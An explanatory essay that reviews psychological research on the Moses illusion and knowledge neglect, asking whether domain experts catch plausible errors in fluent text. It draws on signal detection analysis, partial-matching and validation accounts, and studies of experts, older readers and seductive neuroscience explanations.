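# Whether domain expertise protects readers from missing plausible errors in fluent text

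## What it means to miss an error one knows to be wrong

The Moses illusion is named after a trick question: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two". They know the story, and if asked a few minutes later who took the animals on the Ark they say Noah, but they don't notice that the question has the wrong man in it. Psychologists call the general phenomenon a semantic illusion, in which a reader fails to notice a wrong detail in a sentence despite knowing the right one. The wrong detail is normally a plausible error, close enough in meaning to the truth that the sentence still seems to fit. Editors, peer reviewers and, lately, professionals who sign off AI-written text all assume that someone who knows a subject well will see such errors. How safe this assumption is depends partly on what goes wrong when a knowledgeable reader misses one.

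### The experiments of 1981

The psychologists Erickson and Mattson first described the effect in three experiments published in 1981. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) summarizes the first, in which people answered questions shown on a computer screen one at a time, for five seconds each. Four of the questions contained a substituted word. The experimenters had warned participants that some questions would have something wrong with them and had given an example, according to an article by the psychologist Lisa Fazio in The Conversation. A separate test checked whether participants knew the fact that the substituted word contradicted ("Who was it that took the animals on the Ark?"). On the Ark question, 80 percent missed the error yet passed this knowledge check. The average across all four questions was 52.3 percent, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach,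 2020).

Erickson and Mattson suspected that people were too busy looking for the number to pay much attention to the name. So they turned the questions into statements ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked people to judge each one true or false. The rate of illusions fell to 26.5 percent. Looking for an answer does seem to make people miss more errors, but they still accepted about a quarter of the false statements when their only task was to judge whether they were true.

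The third experiment varied the wrong name. Names related in meaning to the right one produced many illusions (33.2 percent in Büttner's table), and names that only sounded like it produced far fewer (13.5 percent). When the question had Nixon taking the animals on the Ark, the illusion disappeared. This last result is the most informative, because readers who skipped the name would have missed Nixon too. People do take in the name, but they accept it when it is close enough to the right one, which psychologists call partial matching.

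Four questions are too few to support a precise percentage, and the published summaries don't agree on every figure. For the ordinary Moses-type questions in the third experiment, Büttner gives 35.8 percent, while Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3 percent, the same figure as for the first experiment. The effect itself is not in doubt, since Speckmann and Unkelbach found it again in four experiments of their own, with 40 questions and 914 people.

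### Ignorance, neglect and silence

A reader who passes over an error may not know the fact it contradicts, may know the fact but not use it, or may notice the error and say nothing. These cases look the same from the outside because the error stays in the text, but they need different remedies, and teaching the fact helps only in the first case.

Psychologists use the term "knowledge neglect" for a failure to rely on stored knowledge. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Brashier, Fazio and colleagues studied it through the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more when they have encountered it before. They found the effect even for statements that people knew to be false, and attributed it to fluency, the ease with which a reader processes a text.

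Only a separate knowledge check can distinguish neglect from ignorance. A reader who accepts a sentence in which Saturn is the largest planet may or may not have learned that it's Jupiter. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) reports that Duke undergraduates missed the error in 41 percent of such questions, counting only students who could show that they had the right answer. Speckmann and Unkelbach measured how much difference the check makes. They gave 200 people 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and then asked about each critical fact directly ("Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?"). People knew the answer 73.2 percent of the time. Dropping every question whose fact a person didn't know lowered the illusion rate only from 54 percent to 52 percent.

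That result holds for facts about Cinderella and Burger King, but in a specialist text a lay reader will miss most errors out of ignorance. An experiment that only compares how many errors experts and laypeople catch therefore can't separate experts' greater knowledge from any greater skill at using what they know. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, examined that skill by testing whether people still overlook errors that contradict what they know in their own field.

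Researchers usually give the check at the end, after people have read the errors, and reading an error can damage the knowledge it contradicts. In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) describe an experiment in which people first saw the Moses version of a question, the Noah version or a version with no name. When later asked questions such as who took the animals on the Ark, people gave the false name 13.8 percent of the time if they had seen it earlier, against 2.7 percent after the correct version and 3.3 percent after the nameless one. So some people who fail the check knew the fact an hour before. Excluding their answers removes the people the error affected most, which makes the illusion look smaller than it is. Fazio and her colleagues avoided this contamination in a study with fictional stories by testing people two weeks before they read anything.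 The check is also strict, as Speckmann and Unkelbach point out, since a person may recognise that Moses is wrong without being able to come up with Noah.

The remaining possibility is that people notice that Moses is wrong but answer "two" out of politeness, because they know what the questioner meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991, in work that Kamas and colleagues review. They told some people to answer literally, saying "can't say" to a faulty question, and others to overlook small errors and answer the gist. If readers normally notice the error and then choose to ignore it, the literal task should be easier, because they don't have to ignore anything. But people were slower and made more mistakes on the literal task.

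Speckmann and Unkelbach showed "can't say" on the screen as an option for every question, and students still gave the Moses answer to 49 percent of the distorted ones. They then offered up to 30 cents for each right answer and deducted the same amount for each wrong one. Across the two paid experiments, people averaged 8.92 Moses answers out of 20 without the bonus and 7.78 with the highest bonus. People with money at stake chose "don't know" more often, but they didn't give more correct answers.

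Few of the errors missed in a laboratory quiz, where nobody minds being corrected, are ones that readers noticed but didn't mention. The same may not be true of a junior reviewer reading a senior colleague's manuscript.

### Three things called expertise

People use the word "expertise" for subject knowledge, for seniority and for skill at checking, and these don't protect against the same failures.

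A domain expert knows a great deal about the subject of a text, as a cardiologist does about hearts. Expertise by definition reduces ignorance of the subject, but whether it also makes readers less likely to neglect what they know is an empirical question. The Moses experiments give some reason for doubt, because participants often missed the error even though nearly all of them knew who built the Ark.

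Seniority, meaning rank and years in the job, tends to go along with subject knowledge, but only loosely. A head of department who has spent ten years on budgets may know less of the current detail than a new postdoc. Senior people are plausibly more willing to point out errors, since they have less to lose by objecting. A study that recruits its "experts" by job title or length of service may therefore be measuring willingness to object rather than knowledge.

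Copy-editors and professional fact-checkers are skilled at checking. They may know nothing about hearts, but they treat each name, date and quantity as a claim that needs a source. This habit directly counters neglect, and it can also make up for ignorance, because a checker who doesn't know a fact looks it up. A cardiologist who reads a paper on heart failure to learn what is new has the knowledge but not the habit. Psychologists would say she lacks a checking mindset, which means reading to judge whether each claim is true rather than to understand or use the text.

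### Sensitivity and criterion

Measuring how well readers catch errors requires two rates. The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a reader reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct statements that the reader flags as wrong. The catch rate alone is close to meaningless, because a reader who marks every sentence as wrong catches every error.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to combine hit and false-alarm rates, assumes that each statement strikes the reader as more or less wrong, and that the reader objects once this impression passes some threshold. False statements feel more wrong than true ones on average, but the two groups overlap. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked people how confident they were in their answers. Those who fell for the illusion were less confident than people answering questions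 without an error, even when they had to respond in a hurry while another task loaded their memory. This fits the theory, since the error seems to have registered with them, but not strongly enough to make them object.

Two quantities then describe a reader. Sensitivity is how far apart true and false statements lie in the reader's impression. The criterion is where the reader puts the threshold. The usual measure of sensitivity is

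d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where "hits" is the catch rate and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the reader can't tell true from false at all. (The formula assumes that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, which is a convenient simplification.)

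Hypothetical reader A catches 70 percent of the errors in a text and flags 10 percent of the correct statements, which gives a d′ of 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. Hypothetical reader B catches only 50 percent of the errors but flags 3 percent of the correct statements, which gives a d′ of 0 + 1.88, or about 1.9. B misses many more errors because he demands more evidence before he objects, though he tells true from false at least as well as A does. If he lowered that threshold until he also flagged 10 percent of the correct statements, he would catch about 73 percent of the errors.

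In a text of 100 claims, ten of them false, A would return 16 queries, seven of them real errors. B would return about eight, five of them real errors. They are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, so which is preferable depends on how much harm a missed error does and on who has to follow up the queries. A third reader with a d′ of 2.5 who, like A, flags 10 percent of correct statements would catch about 89 percent of the errors. Only greater sensitivity lets a reader catch more errors without raising more false alarms, and knowledge of the subject ought to supply it. Reading to check for errors ought mainly to move the criterion.

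Kamas and colleagues applied this analysis to the Moses illusion. In one experiment, some students answered questions while watching for distorted ones, and others only watched for distortions. On facts the students turned out to know, those who only watched caught 62 percent of the distortions, against 40 percent for the others, but they also flagged 11 percent of the sound questions, against 5 percent. Sensitivity didn't differ reliably between the groups (the group averages work out to a d′ of roughly 1.5 and 1.4). Part of the apparent gain in detection arose because the students who only watched had no "don't know" button. Both groups treated nearly the same share of distorted questions as sound, 38 and 37 percent.

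Printing the suspect word in capitals raised sensitivity a little, but it also made students more likely to object to sound questions, and they still accepted about a quarter of the errors. The only change that improved sensitivity without shifting the criterion was asking some students, just before the Ark question, about something that distinguishes Moses from Noah, such as which sea Moses parted. Their illusion rate was 30 percent, compared with 41 or 42 percent after other questions. Having the relevant knowledge fresh in mind seems to have helped students in a way that trying harder did not.

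Kamas and colleagues raise a concern about earlier research that also applies to any test of reviewers. In 1988, Brédart and Modolo showed that people reject the false name far more often when the sentence emphasizes it ("It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark"). But they did not include matching true sentences about Noah, so their readers may have become better at seeing the error or just more suspicious of any name emphasized this way. Either change would raise the catch rate.

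## Experts reading about their own field

Nearly everyone knows that Noah built the Ark, but few people have studied the story closely. In 1990, Reder and Cleeremans, two psychologists who worked on the partial-matching account, predicted that the Moses illusion only affects facts people know in this casual way, so a biblical scholar would never fall for it. According to Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016), in *The Psychology of Learning and Motivation*, other researchers also assumed that people neglect weakly held knowledge but would notice an error that contradicts their expertise. If that were right, expert reviewers would rarely miss plausible errors in their own subject.

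### Biologists and historians

Cantor and Marsh doubted the assumption because experts rely on rules of thumb in many other tasks. They recruited graduate students in biology and history and gave them questions from both fields. Some questions contained a false presupposition, an untrue claim that is taken for granted in the question. For example, a reader can answer "California" to "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" without noticing that the prospectors of 1849 were searching for gold. Another question was about the number of oxygen atoms in water, but it included a reference to water's two helium atoms instead of its two hydrogen atoms. The students had to answer the questions while watching for errors.

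These errors are plausible in the same way as the one in the Moses illusion. Helium is next to hydrogen in the periodic table, and people have gone west to dig for both oil and gold.

Every student was an expert on one set of questions and a layperson on the other. This is a better design than comparing professionals with the general public, who differ in many ways besides knowledge. If history students were simply bolder or more careful than biology students, they would have caught more errors in both fields. Instead, according to Fazio's article in The Conversation, each group was less likely than the other to answer faulty questions about its own field.

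Knowledge is the obvious explanation for an advantage that switches between groups depending on the subject, but it may not be the only one. A biologist may also feel more entitled to object to an odd biology question than to an odd history question. Such a difference in criterion could produce the same pattern. To rule it out, one would have to compare how often the students flagged sound questions inside and outside their field.

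Expertise weakened the illusion, but experts still missed about a third of the errors, Marsh and colleagues report. In four experiments that Reder and Kusbit published in 1991, participants who had to take each question literally had illusion rates of 32 to 35 percent, according to figures listed by Speckmann and Unkelbach. The comparison is rough because the questions and formats were different, but it suggests that a biology student reading about biology does about as well as other people do on ordinary Moses-type questions. Training may make a specialist subject as familiar to the expert as the Ark is to everyone else, and that much familiarity evidently doesn't prevent the illusion.

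Skimming does not seem to explain why the experts missed errors. People who know a subject well can predict much of what a sentence will say, and may barely look at the words they expect. Cantor and Marsh tested this explanation by printing the critical words in bold and underlining them. If the experts were skipping those words, the emphasis should have helped them more than it helped the non-experts. It did not, and the illusion persisted. Capitals had a similarly small effect in Kamas and colleagues' experiment.

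Emphasis can even make readers more likely to repeat false information on a later test. Fazio (2018) describes this result from an experiment in which she and her colleagues printed the critical information in stories in red and told readers to pay particular attention to it. The readers evidently attended to the wrong word without comparing it with what they knew. Cantor and Marsh similarly conclude that their experts sometimes judged truth by a shortcut instead of retrieving the fact.

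Cantor and Marsh also gave a general knowledge test afterwards. Expertise made students less likely to reproduce the errors, but the experts still repeated a small portion of them. For example, a historian who had missed the error about oil might later answer "oil" when asked what the forty-niners wanted. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, had already found that people who weren't chosen for their expertise repeated errors they had overlooked, even when they had known the right fact beforehand.

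So a reviewer who misses an error may repeat it, at least for a while, though the damage is probably not permanent. Marsh and colleagues argue that the error coexists with the correct fact in memory instead of overwriting it. Their main evidence is that people often recover the right answer as the memory of the false one fades.

### How far the result carries

Although graduate students aren't senior practitioners, a professor probably wouldn't have been much more likely to catch the helium. A biology student knows what water is made of about as firmly as a professor does, so another twenty years in the field would add little relevant knowledge. Longer experience should matter more for specialist details that students haven't learned yet, where they miss errors because they don't know the facts.

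The students' "own field" was also very broad. Someone writing a thesis on medieval France is only loosely an expert on the California gold rush, and might well catch more errors in a chapter about medieval France. How much this matters depends on how closely an organisation can match reviewers to texts. A journal tries to find people who work on a manuscript's exact topic, while a hospital or a law firm may have to rely on someone from the right department.

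The students had to answer each question as well as check it, and people in the earlier experiments missed more errors when they had an answer to look for. Experts who only had to check might therefore catch more than two thirds of the errors, though perhaps partly because they would object more readily. But it is unclear whether working reviewers ever only check. A doctor reading a draft summary of a patient's history, for example, mostly wants to know what to do next, much as the student wanted to find a state.

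In other ways the experiment was easier than real work. The students were looking for errors, and errors are common in experiments of this kind. Half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions were distorted, a far higher proportion than in any competent document. Marsh and colleagues, discussing the work of Bottoms and colleagues, note that readers are less likely to catch the problem with Moses when trick questions are rare. An expert would therefore presumably catch a smaller share of the few errors in a careful report than the quiz suggests.

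Reading a document also differs from answering a string of single questions. A wrong detail on one page may clash with a right one on another, which can help the reader notice the error. But following a long text takes effort, and Marsh and colleagues argue that people settle for close-enough matches more readily when they have little attention left for monitoring. Their example is a novel reader busy keeping track of characters and storylines. A technical argument plausibly makes similar demands on a reviewer.

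The closest evidence on longer texts comes from ordinary readers. In a 2006 study, Marsh and Fazio had people read stories one sentence at a time and press a key whenever they noticed an error, such as a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean. Half of the facts were easy, known by 70 percent of people in an earlier survey, and half were hard, known by 15 percent. Readers caught 35 percent of the errors about easy facts and 31 percent of those about hard facts, so knowledge seems to have made almost no difference.

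Readers also raised false alarms, flagging 17 percent of the correct statements about easy facts and 26 percent of those about hard facts. Combined with the rates at which they caught errors, this gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.6 for easy facts and 0.15 for hard ones, so readers could tell true from false somewhat better where they were likely to know the answer. Many of the catches on hard facts must have been lucky guesses, because twice as many readers objected as could be expected to know the answer. However, sentences that omitted the critical detail showed the opposite pattern, with more false alarms on easy facts (26 percent against 17). The evidence that knowledge helped is therefore weak in these stories, and even a d′ of 0.6 is poor.

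### Older readers

Comparing older and younger readers is another way to test whether knowledge protects against errors. People keep learning facts through adult life, so older adults tend to know more than students, even when researchers haven't selected them for their knowledge.

The best evidence that knowledge protects readers comes from research on the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a statement makes it seem truer. Earlier experiments had found this effect even for statements people knew were false. *Competing cues* (Brashier, Umanath and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this also holds for older adults. In two experiments, people read statements that contradicted stored knowledge and then took a knowledge check. Repetition swayed older adults only when they lacked the relevant knowledge, but it swayed young adults even when they had it. The dissertation *Heuristics for Truth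 Across the Lifespan* reports the same result from what appear to be the same two experiments, so it doesn't add a second confirmation.

The amount people know may not explain the whole difference. Older and younger adults also differ in other ways, including what they pay attention to. On the items that matter here, both groups had the relevant knowledge, but the older adults were the ones who used it. The dissertation gives some reason to think this isn't specific to age, because young adults also drew on their knowledge later if they had judged whether the statements were true when they first saw them.

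Studies of error detection are less encouraging. Marsh and colleagues cite Umanath and Marsh's 2012 work on ageing and an earlier study by Fazio and Marsh as evidence that knowing a fact doesn't help readers detect errors that contradict it. Older adults also fall for the ordinary Moses question, though they name Noah when asked directly who took the animals on the ark.

These results are compatible because the tasks differed. Someone rating a statement for truth is judging the claim itself, while someone who meets the same claim in a story or a question treats it as background. Older readers' knowledge seems to help much more with rating claims than with noticing false ones mentioned in passing. Most false details in a document are mentioned in passing, so an expert who could correct any of them when asked may still miss some.

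### Irrelevant neuroscience and a meaningless equation

Psychologists have also tested whether training protects people from text that merely sounds scientific. In 2008 Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or a bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. For some participants, the explanations included a remark about brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which explained nothing further.

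Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts to rate how satisfying they found good and bad explanations, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. It lowered the experts' ratings of the good explanations.

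In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the test online with 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to professors in neuroscience and related fields. The added neuroscience again impressed people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. Experts rated the bad explanations lower with neuroscience than without it. To this extent, the results support the idea that training protects readers.

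In the same data, people rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, on a scale from −3 to +3. Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that this gap widened with expertise. Some experts with years in academia gave two or three points to an explanation that only restated the finding. Expertise had made people less impressed by talk of brains, but it had not clearly made them better at telling good explanations from bad ones.

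The experiment behind that second finding could easily have missed a modest advantage, because only 84 of its 430 participants had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and in philosophy. Their experts separated good explanations from bad ones much more sharply, with average ratings of 1.53 and −0.66, though individual ratings varied a great deal.

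Small groups are a problem throughout this research. Väth and colleagues also used one item from the original study as a classroom exercise with 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates between 2008 and 2022. The results varied considerably from year to year, and a clear pattern appeared only after about 400 students had taken part. The good explanation then did best without any neuroscience, as it had with Weisberg's experts but not with her students. Weisberg's groups of 22 students and 48 experts are therefore weak evidence for a claim about what happens at each stage of training.

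The effect on laypeople is better established. Väth and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect of neuroscience on laypeople's ratings and evidence that expertise reduces it. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) showed that people prefer longer explanations and, independently, ones that mention the brain.

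The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that people are drawn to any irrelevant detail from a more basic science, such as chemistry jargon in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. Three preregistered online experiments, published as *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025), failed to reproduce this effect. If laypeople aren't drawn to such details, there is no effect for expertise to protect against.

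In a similar study in 2012, Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts. He added a sentence to one abstract containing an equation from an unrelated paper, and the equation made no sense in its new context. People tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine showed no such preference.

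The absence of a preference may mean that readers trained in mathematics saw that the equation was nonsense. It could also mean that scientists who see equations every day paid no attention to this one. Eriksson's ratings can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference would matter to an editor.

All of these experiments also differ from the helium question because they measure how highly people rate an argument. They contain no false details, so they can't show how often readers catch one. The bad explanation of why people overestimate others' knowledge accurately describes what people do but doesn't explain it. A neuroscientist could mark down every such explanation and still miss the word "parietal" where the author should have written "frontal". The irrelevant brain scans are also conspicuous, and neuroscientists have had many chances to learn to distrust them, whereas a plausible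 error has no such feature to alert the reader.

People who consider themselves experts in a field may be especially ready to accept made-up terms as real. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, describes experiments in which the psychologist Stav Atir asked participants how familiar they were with various terms, some of which she had made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more likely they were to claim knowledge of financial terms that don't exist. The same was true of biology, literature, philosophy and geography. In one experiment Atir warned 49 people that some of the terms would be made up, but those who rated themselves as experts were still more likely to claim confidently that they knew them.

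Atir measured how much people believed they knew, so real experts may do better. But people often decide whether to review a text based on this belief, and in the study, a warning that some items were false didn't correct for it.

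## How knowledge is consulted during reading, and how expertise can hide an error

Cantor and Marsh's graduate students knew their subjects, and printing the critical words in bold did not help them see which ones were wrong. The trouble therefore seems to lie in how readers compare the words on the page with what is in memory, rather than in what the students had learned or where they were looking. On the partial-matching account, this comparison is approximate by nature. Other psychologists stress that readers constantly and automatically check what they read against what they know. But this checking is not thorough enough to keep experts from missing errors.

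### Partial matching

Reder and Kusbit arrived at partial matching in 1991 by ruling out other explanations, which Kamas and colleagues review. One was politeness. Another was that people don't take in the wrong word, in which case they should spend less time on it when they miss the error. Reder and Kusbit timed reading word by word, and readers spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it.

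People might also fail to recall the relevant fact. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had participants study the facts before answering the questions. Participants then knew more of the answers and gave them faster, but they caught no more of the errors.

Kamas and colleagues had students read 72 facts, such as "Noah took two animals of each kind into the ark", for at least five and a half seconds each. The students still accepted 29 percent of the questions that then distorted these facts. The rate was 24 percent when they had studied the fact with the word later distorted in capitals (NOAH) and 33 percent when the answer was in capitals (TWO), but their ability to tell distorted questions from accurate ones didn't differ reliably. Asking experts to refresh their knowledge before they review a document may therefore help less than one would hope.

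The remaining explanation is that the error arises in the matching itself. On this account, the words of a question activate related concepts in memory, and the activation spreads to a stored structure that holds the answer, such as the story of the Ark. Whether the reader accepts a word depends on the number and strength of its connections to that structure. If the overlap is large enough, the reader carries on; if not, the reader looks more closely. The overlap required varies with the situation. Park and Reder, whom Beucler and colleagues quote, describe a first pass that flags a possible mismatch and then a careful inspection that may confirm it, so an error that the first pass misses is never inspected.

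Kamas and colleagues point out that Noah and Moses are both old, bearded biblical characters known for stories about water. Nixon has none of these features. Beucler and colleagues add that Noah and Moses are both male leaders, but so was Nixon, which suggests that some features matter far more than others.

Some made-up numbers show how the threshold works. Suppose a reader's idea of the man in the Ark story consists of five equally weighted features: he is a biblical figure, he is old and bearded, he is the hero of a story about water, he built the boat, and he had three sons. Moses has three of the five, an overlap of 60 percent, and Nixon has none. A reader who accepts anything over 50 percent will accept Moses and reject Nixon. With a threshold of 70 percent, the reader would reject Moses but also "the old sailor", even though that phrase refers to Noah.

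Kamas and colleagues think partial matching is necessary because people seldom need a fact in exactly the words in which they learned it, so a memory that required exact matches would often fail them. They cite S., a man studied by the psychologist Alexander Luria. S. remembered exactly what he saw and heard, but had trouble recognising people's faces because their expressions kept changing.

The account also explains why emphasizing Moses's name does so little to help readers notice the error. Kamas and colleagues suppose that Moses gets a sixth of the activation available for the whole question, and a quarter once something makes the name stand out. The extra activation spreads over all of Moses's features, including those he shares with Noah. If 60 percent of Moses's activation supported the wrong reading before, 60 percent still does. Asking students which sea Moses parted did improve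 their sensitivity, because it strengthened a feature that Noah lacks.

The same analysis applies to Cantor and Marsh's question about water's two helium atoms. Helium and hydrogen are neighbours in the periodic table, both are very light gases used in balloons, and their names start with the same letter. The relevant difference is that helium forms practically no compounds, whereas hydrogen burns to form water. If the question had mentioned two iron atoms, most laypeople would probably have noticed the error. A biology graduate knows that helium is inert, which is enough to reject it, but she is trying to remember how many oxygen atoms there are, and nothing in the question prompts her to recall what she knows about inert gases.

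The rest of the sentence makes the error easier to overlook. "Animals", "two of each kind" and "Ark" are enough to identify the story without a name. Reder's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University attributes missed mismatches to heavy activation from the other elements in the question. Barton and Sanford showed something similar in 1993 with the question of where to bury the survivors of an air crash. According to Kamas and colleagues, extra information relevant to the answer made people worse at noticing the problem, while irrelevant information made no difference.

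Specialist prose contains many related terms. Most of them bring little to mind for a layperson, but an expert needs only two or three to know what the sentence is about. By the time she reaches the wrong word, she may already have a good idea of what should be there.

Besides overlap in meaning, a shared name may let a wrong word go unnoticed. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes questions such as what famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept these questions, even though they know that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. He has little in common with Neil Armstrong except a surname, yet this illusion was as common as the Moses illusion in identical sentences. Combining the two kinds of confusion produced even more illusions. Erickson and Mattson had found that names that only sounded like the right one fooled few people,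 so a shared surname is evidently a stronger link. Specialist literature has many such pairs, including researchers with the same surname and proteins whose names differ by a digit.

### Validation

In 1991 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people initially accept whatever they understand, and can only "unbelieve" it afterwards with some effort. He and his colleagues had tested this with statements about things nobody could know about, such as an imaginary animal called a glark. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, objected that readers normally do know something about the subject of a text. They proposed that people routinely compare what they read with what they know, whether or not they mean to, and that this takes little effort if the knowledge is accessible, relevant and certain. Psychologists call this comparison validation.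 An expert's knowledge of her field would seem to meet all three conditions.

In the first of their four experiments, 36 psychology students read 96 short statements, each followed by the word "true" or "false". Some statements touched on firm beliefs ("Soft soap is edible") and others on matters people were unsure about ("Tooth paste contains sulfur"). In half the trials the students also had to react to a tone, which took up some of their attention. Later they had to judge quickly whether each statement was true. For false statements on uncertain matters, the distraction lowered accuracy from 55 to 45 percent. For false statements that contradicted firm beliefs, accuracy was 83 percent without the distraction and 79 percent with it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is safer to conclude that knowledge reduced the harm than that it removed it.

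Another 38 students read only statements about which they had firm beliefs. Richter and colleagues told some of them to remember whether each statement was true, and others to remember only the statements. The instruction made no detectable difference to how accurately they later judged the statements, though the groups were so small that a moderate difference could have been missed. The students seemed to have assessed the truth of what they read even when told only to memorise it.

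The remaining experiments tested this more directly. Students saw three-word sentences one word at a time and had to say whether a given word was spelled correctly, so the truth of the sentence was irrelevant. When the last word was spelled correctly, 32 students took an average of 893 milliseconds to say so if the sentence was false and 744 if it was true. In a faster version, 37 students also took longer to say "no" to a misspelled word (758 milliseconds) than "yes" to a correct one (697) when the sentence was true.

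Richter and colleagues called this the epistemic Stroop effect, after the classic test in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. The students had evidently registered whether the sentences were true, although nobody had asked them to, and this slowed them down. The researchers had roughly matched the true and false sentences for how strongly their words were associated, so odd word combinations are unlikely to explain the delay.

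This is good evidence that readers validate, but the false statements in these experiments were not plausible errors. In a pilot study, people had almost unanimously judged them false, with great confidence. "Soft soap is edible" isn't a slightly altered version of a true statement that a reader might mistake it for, so it resembles the Ark question with Nixon more than the one with Moses. The sentences also asserted the false part rather than taking it for granted.

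A later model of reading, O'Brien and Cook's RI-Val (resonance, integration and validation), combines routine checking with partial matching. *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) explains that the words being read first activate related information from earlier in the text and from long-term memory. The reader then links the new information to the old and validates the link. These steps happen automatically and continue in the background even after the reader has started the next sentence. Readers move on when the text seems coherent enough to them, a point O'Brien and Cook call the coherence threshold. Validation in this model compares features, so a link may pass because enough of them overlap, without a deeper analysis of how they fit together.

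If validation continues after the reader has moved on, signs of difficulty should appear late. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* reports such a delay for phrases that referred incorrectly to something earlier in a text. Readers' difficulty showed only in late measures, such as how often they looked back. They mostly looked back within the same line and rarely further than a line or two, which was too short a distance to reach the passage that would have resolved the difficulty. They resolved it from memory instead. An expert has far more to draw on in memory, and so perhaps even less reason to look back.

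Readers may also slow down at an inconsistency without noticing it. Frick and Schüler describe experiments that Singer and colleagues published in 2023, using short stories in which, for example, some men play a card game early on and chess later. People read the inconsistent sentences more slowly. But in another experiment, people who were asked to judge whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it accepted nearly half of the inconsistent ones.

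Frick and Schüler repeated the task in three experiments. The first used 20 stories of about 16 sentences each and analysed data from 180 people. In all three, readers judged every sentence but still overlooked at least 40 percent of the inconsistencies. Illustrating the earlier event with a picture didn't help, and readers overlooked even more inconsistencies when a sentence contradicted an earlier picture. Reviewers plausibly have the same difficulty when comparing a chart with the paragraph that describes it.

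Knowledge of the subject helps little with inconsistencies of this kind, because the fact that would expose them exists only in the text. A grandmaster can learn that the men in the story were playing cards only by reading it. Experts should do better when their knowledge connects the two conflicting statements, for instance if a report gives a patient's weight on one page and a dose suited only to a much heavier person on another.

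### What the accounts imply for experts

On the partial-matching account, experts know more of the features that distinguish similar things, so an error has to be closer to the truth for them to miss it. The account still allows them to miss some errors, so Reder and Cleeremans's prediction about biblical scholars went further than their theory required. On the validation account, experts' knowledge comes to mind easily and they are sure of it, so they should detect a conflict without effort.

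Routine validation and partial matching both fit the finding that experts catch more errors in their own field than outside it. But experts still miss a third of the errors, which is harder to reconcile with routine validation. A biology student's knowledge of what water consists of is accessible, certain and relevant, yet it didn't guarantee that she would object to helium. Studying the facts beforehand didn't help Reder and Kusbit's participants either. However, partial matching alone doesn't explain why a false sentence slows people down on a spelling test that has nothing to do with its truth.

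RI-Val can accommodate all of these results, but partly because its threshold varies from reader to reader and text to text, which lets it explain almost any catch rate after the fact. A stricter test would give experts and laypeople the same errors at several distances from the truth. Partial matching predicts that experts will have a small advantage on errors as crude as Nixon, which everybody catches, and the largest advantage on errors that laypeople accept but that the extra features an expert knows can rule out. The advantage should shrink again for errors so close to the truth that even those features don't distinguish them from it. Cantor and Marsh averaged over many questions, so their result can't show whether it does.

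### Quick answers and second looks

Park and Reder's careful inspection sounds slow and deliberate. If noticing an error always required it, an expert reading at her normal speed would be likely to miss errors. Beucler and colleagues tested whether it does by asking people each question twice. In their first experiment, 100 Americans answered 20 trivia questions, half of them distorted. They first had five seconds to answer each question while holding a pattern of crosses in memory. They then saw the question again and could take as long as they liked.

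Participants recognised 20 percent of the distorted questions as faulty at the first attempt and 36 percent at the second. Of the distorted questions they eventually got right, they had already got 46 percent right at the first attempt, under pressure. Beucler and colleagues then cut the time limit to four seconds and made the pattern harder to remember. Recognition at the first attempt fell to 13 percent, and the share of eventual successes that had been right from the start fell to 28 percent. Some people therefore notice the error almost at once, though this happens less often when time and attention are short.

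Even with unlimited time, people in the first experiment corrected only about a fifth of their initial mistakes, although the instructions had told them that some questions were impossible to answer. They got 63 percent of the distorted questions wrong both times and corrected themselves on 17 percent. Having the same person reread a text more slowly seems to be a weak safeguard.

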